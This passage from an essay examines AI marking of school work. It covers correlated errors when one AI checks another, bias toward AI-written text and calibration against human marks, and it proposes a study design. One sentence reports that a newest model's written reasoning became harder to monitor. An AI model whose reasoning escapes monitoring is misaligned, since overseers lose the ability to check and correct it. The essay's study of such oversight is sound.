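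However, there is an imbalance between teacher and vendor. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relationship in which people can ask for information, discuss it and impose a consequence. A parent can ask a teacher for information and discuss it, and the school can impose a consequence. A teacher usually can't do any of these with an AI company, and her school's main sanction is to end the contract. Ending it gets harder once the school relies on the product and has few experienced markers left. Yao also warns that schools can become dependent on platforms they can't audit. Nobody seems to have measured whether this dependence grows as the products improve.

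### One AI checking another

A school that is short of markers may use a second AI to check the first. If each AI marks 5% of scripts wrongly and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 250 of every 100,000 scripts. If the second AI repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both will be wrong on 3,000.

Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation $\phi$ between the two models' errors. If each is wrong on a proportion $p$ of scripts, then

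$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \phi\,p\,(1 - p)$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured $\phi$ for nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the average $\phi$ for ten other LLMs that judged which of two AI answers was better. The last column applies the formula to a 5% error rate.

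| Pair of models | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.25% |
| Kohli, least similar pair | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, average pair | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| Kohli, average pair | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Kohli, most similar pair | 0.60 | 3.1% |

The 3% example is therefore close to the worst pair Kohli found. A typical pair would do better, but would still let through five to eight times as many errors as two independent markers. These figures are only a guide, because neither task was marking and the models in Kohli's main test were wrong about 30% of the time, not 5%.

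Two models that are both wrong often agree, so comparing their marks may not alert anyone to the error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% if they had guessed. The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it doesn't mean that one model repeats 60% of the other's errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

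Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel of $k$ models is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between pairs. For the nine models the answer is about 2.2, and when all nine agreed, roughly one verdict in eleven was still wrong. People's errors overlap too, but less: Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same task, presumably in panels of the same size, is 5.8. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes when they counted each judgement as right or wrong. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time.

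Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This doesn't necessarily mean that more errors go undetected when one model checks another. If two older models are each wrong on 10% of scripts, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, both are wrong on 2.8% of scripts. If two newer models are each wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on about 2.2%. That is fewer shared errors overall, but the second model now shares 43% of the first one's errors, up from 28%, so it catches a smaller proportion of them even though it marks more accurately.

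None of these studies measured errors in marking, but the comparison on psychology essays is consistent with their findings, since its three models agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners. Reading the first model's reasoning may not help the checker either. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Choosing a checker less similar to the first AI does help. Li, Yu and Li replaced at most two models in panels of five or seven, usually swapping strong models for weaker ones that made different mistakes. The panels became much more varied and slightly more accurate. A department with a set of human-marked scripts can similarly choose the second AI that catches the most errors made by the first. This may not be the AI that agrees most with the human marks overall.

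### Whether AI markers favour AI-written work

Shared habits would be a bigger problem if AI markers also preferred AI-written prose, because students who used AI would gain marks that a human reader wouldn't give them. The evidence on this conflicts. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that LLM scoring tends to favour text written by GPT models over human writing. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the opposite. Human markers gave student and AI-written essays almost identical averages of about 66, while the AI markers scored the AI-written ones lower in nearly every test.

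Smaller checks don't settle whether AI models favour AI-written text, so a department can't assume a preference in either direction. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports no sign that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured its own short factual answers. In *MAGIC* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini leaned towards AI-written feedback and two human readers didn't, but the comparison used only 12 pairs of comments.

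Kim and colleagues found a narrower risk when they used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The first model gave credit for wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. A student who copies an error from one chatbot could therefore get credit for it from another. A mark scheme with the correct answer should prevent most of this, as long as a person has checked the scheme.

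### The case that AI gives teachers more control

Educators never had complete control over human marking. A head of department who suspects that a tutor marked harshly late one night can't have the same tutor mark the same essays again in the same state, but she can come much closer to this with an AI. Sunkavalli's models scored each essay at least three times, and he saved more than 110,000 requests and responses word for word. This let him show that two models differed by as much as 219 points on the 1,000-point scale, a difference that wasn't visible in their similar correlations with human scores. Rerunning the chat exams likewise showed that the fault was in the method, which nobody could have established by asking a human examiner to try again.

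Once a department has measured an AI's harshness, it can adjust the marks to correct for it. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove most of the error that such an adjustment can fix. In the worst case, the rate of false fails at a cut-off score dropped from 56% to 10%. The adjustment didn't settle disagreements about particular essays. A department correcting six tutors this way would need a separate sample for each, rather than one for the AI. Correcting the AI depends on the model staying available and on someone keeping the records.

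Accuracy is improving too. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of earlier studies, found that GPT-4 usually agreed with human raters better than GPT-3.5 did. Some recent systems match or beat the consistency of human markers. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* covers a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, each marked by two people. The two marks differed by an average of 2.61 out of 35, while the best AI set-up had an average error of 1.64. However, that set-up was the best of 171, and the comparison favours the AI if its error was measured against the average of the two human marks, which is steadier than either mark alone.

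Other results are good but less impressive. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports average errors of 2.7 to 5.0 points on a 27-point scale. Most of the AI's scores for ninth-grade essays fell within the range of the two human graders, but it did less well on twelfth-grade essays. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), an LLM could replace one human rater on most of 103 criteria without reducing agreement within the group, but on one medical criterion, adding an LLM took the group from perfect agreement to none. If errors keep falling like this, teachers correcting a smaller share of them may be acceptable, as in the example of 18 wrong marks instead of 50.

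Whether teachers' control is worth keeping as AI improves depends on what it is for. Yao argues that the case for human learning shouldn't rest on AI's present failures, because those may disappear. The same is true of the case for teachers' control. If its only purpose is to catch errors, it matters less as errors become rarer. But somebody also has to decide what deserves credit. Williamson points out that a system trained on past marks captures examiners' judgement at one moment, and could keep a subject's standards fixed when teachers would have changed them. If a history department decides to value local sources more highly, an accurate copy of last year's marks can't show whether that decision was right.

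Using AI to check human markers avoids much of this difficulty, because three of the four mechanisms barely apply. Teachers still mark every script, so they keep their skill and their knowledge of the students. There is always an independent human mark, provided the teacher marks first. If the vendor changes the model, this affects which scripts get a second look, but not the marks themselves. Only errors that the AI and the teacher share remain a problem. The school also gets every mark checked, which it could never have paid a second person to do. This arrangement doesn't save marking time, which is probably why schools will be tempted by the other one.

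Teachers may resist that temptation. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a multi-year project in which teachers wanted to be able to configure and override an AI that paired their students, and many teachers in *Relief or displacement?* described setting limits to protect their own judgement. But these are statements of what teachers want, and the Greek teachers who distrusted AI still left much of its harsh marking uncorrected.

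### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have followed the same teachers across model generations. Sunkavalli compared successive models without any teachers. The Norwegian trial followed the same people, but they were doctors using a single version of one product. The experiments on planted errors tested each teacher once. The logs from Tutoria, the Brazilian feedback platform, cover a change from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, so they might allow a first comparison if enough teachers used both.

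A proper test would have the same teachers mark some scripts without AI each year and review AI marks on others, with errors of the same size planted in a few of those marks each time. A second group who seldom used AI would do the same, to allow for the effects of age, experience and changes in the syllabus. If the regular users' own marks became less accurate, they would be losing skill. If their own marks stayed accurate but they corrected fewer planted errors, the more likely cause would be trust in the AI or a lack of time, and more practice at marking wouldn't fix it. If neither changed over several generations of models, the claim that control weakens as AI improves would be wrong for those teachers.
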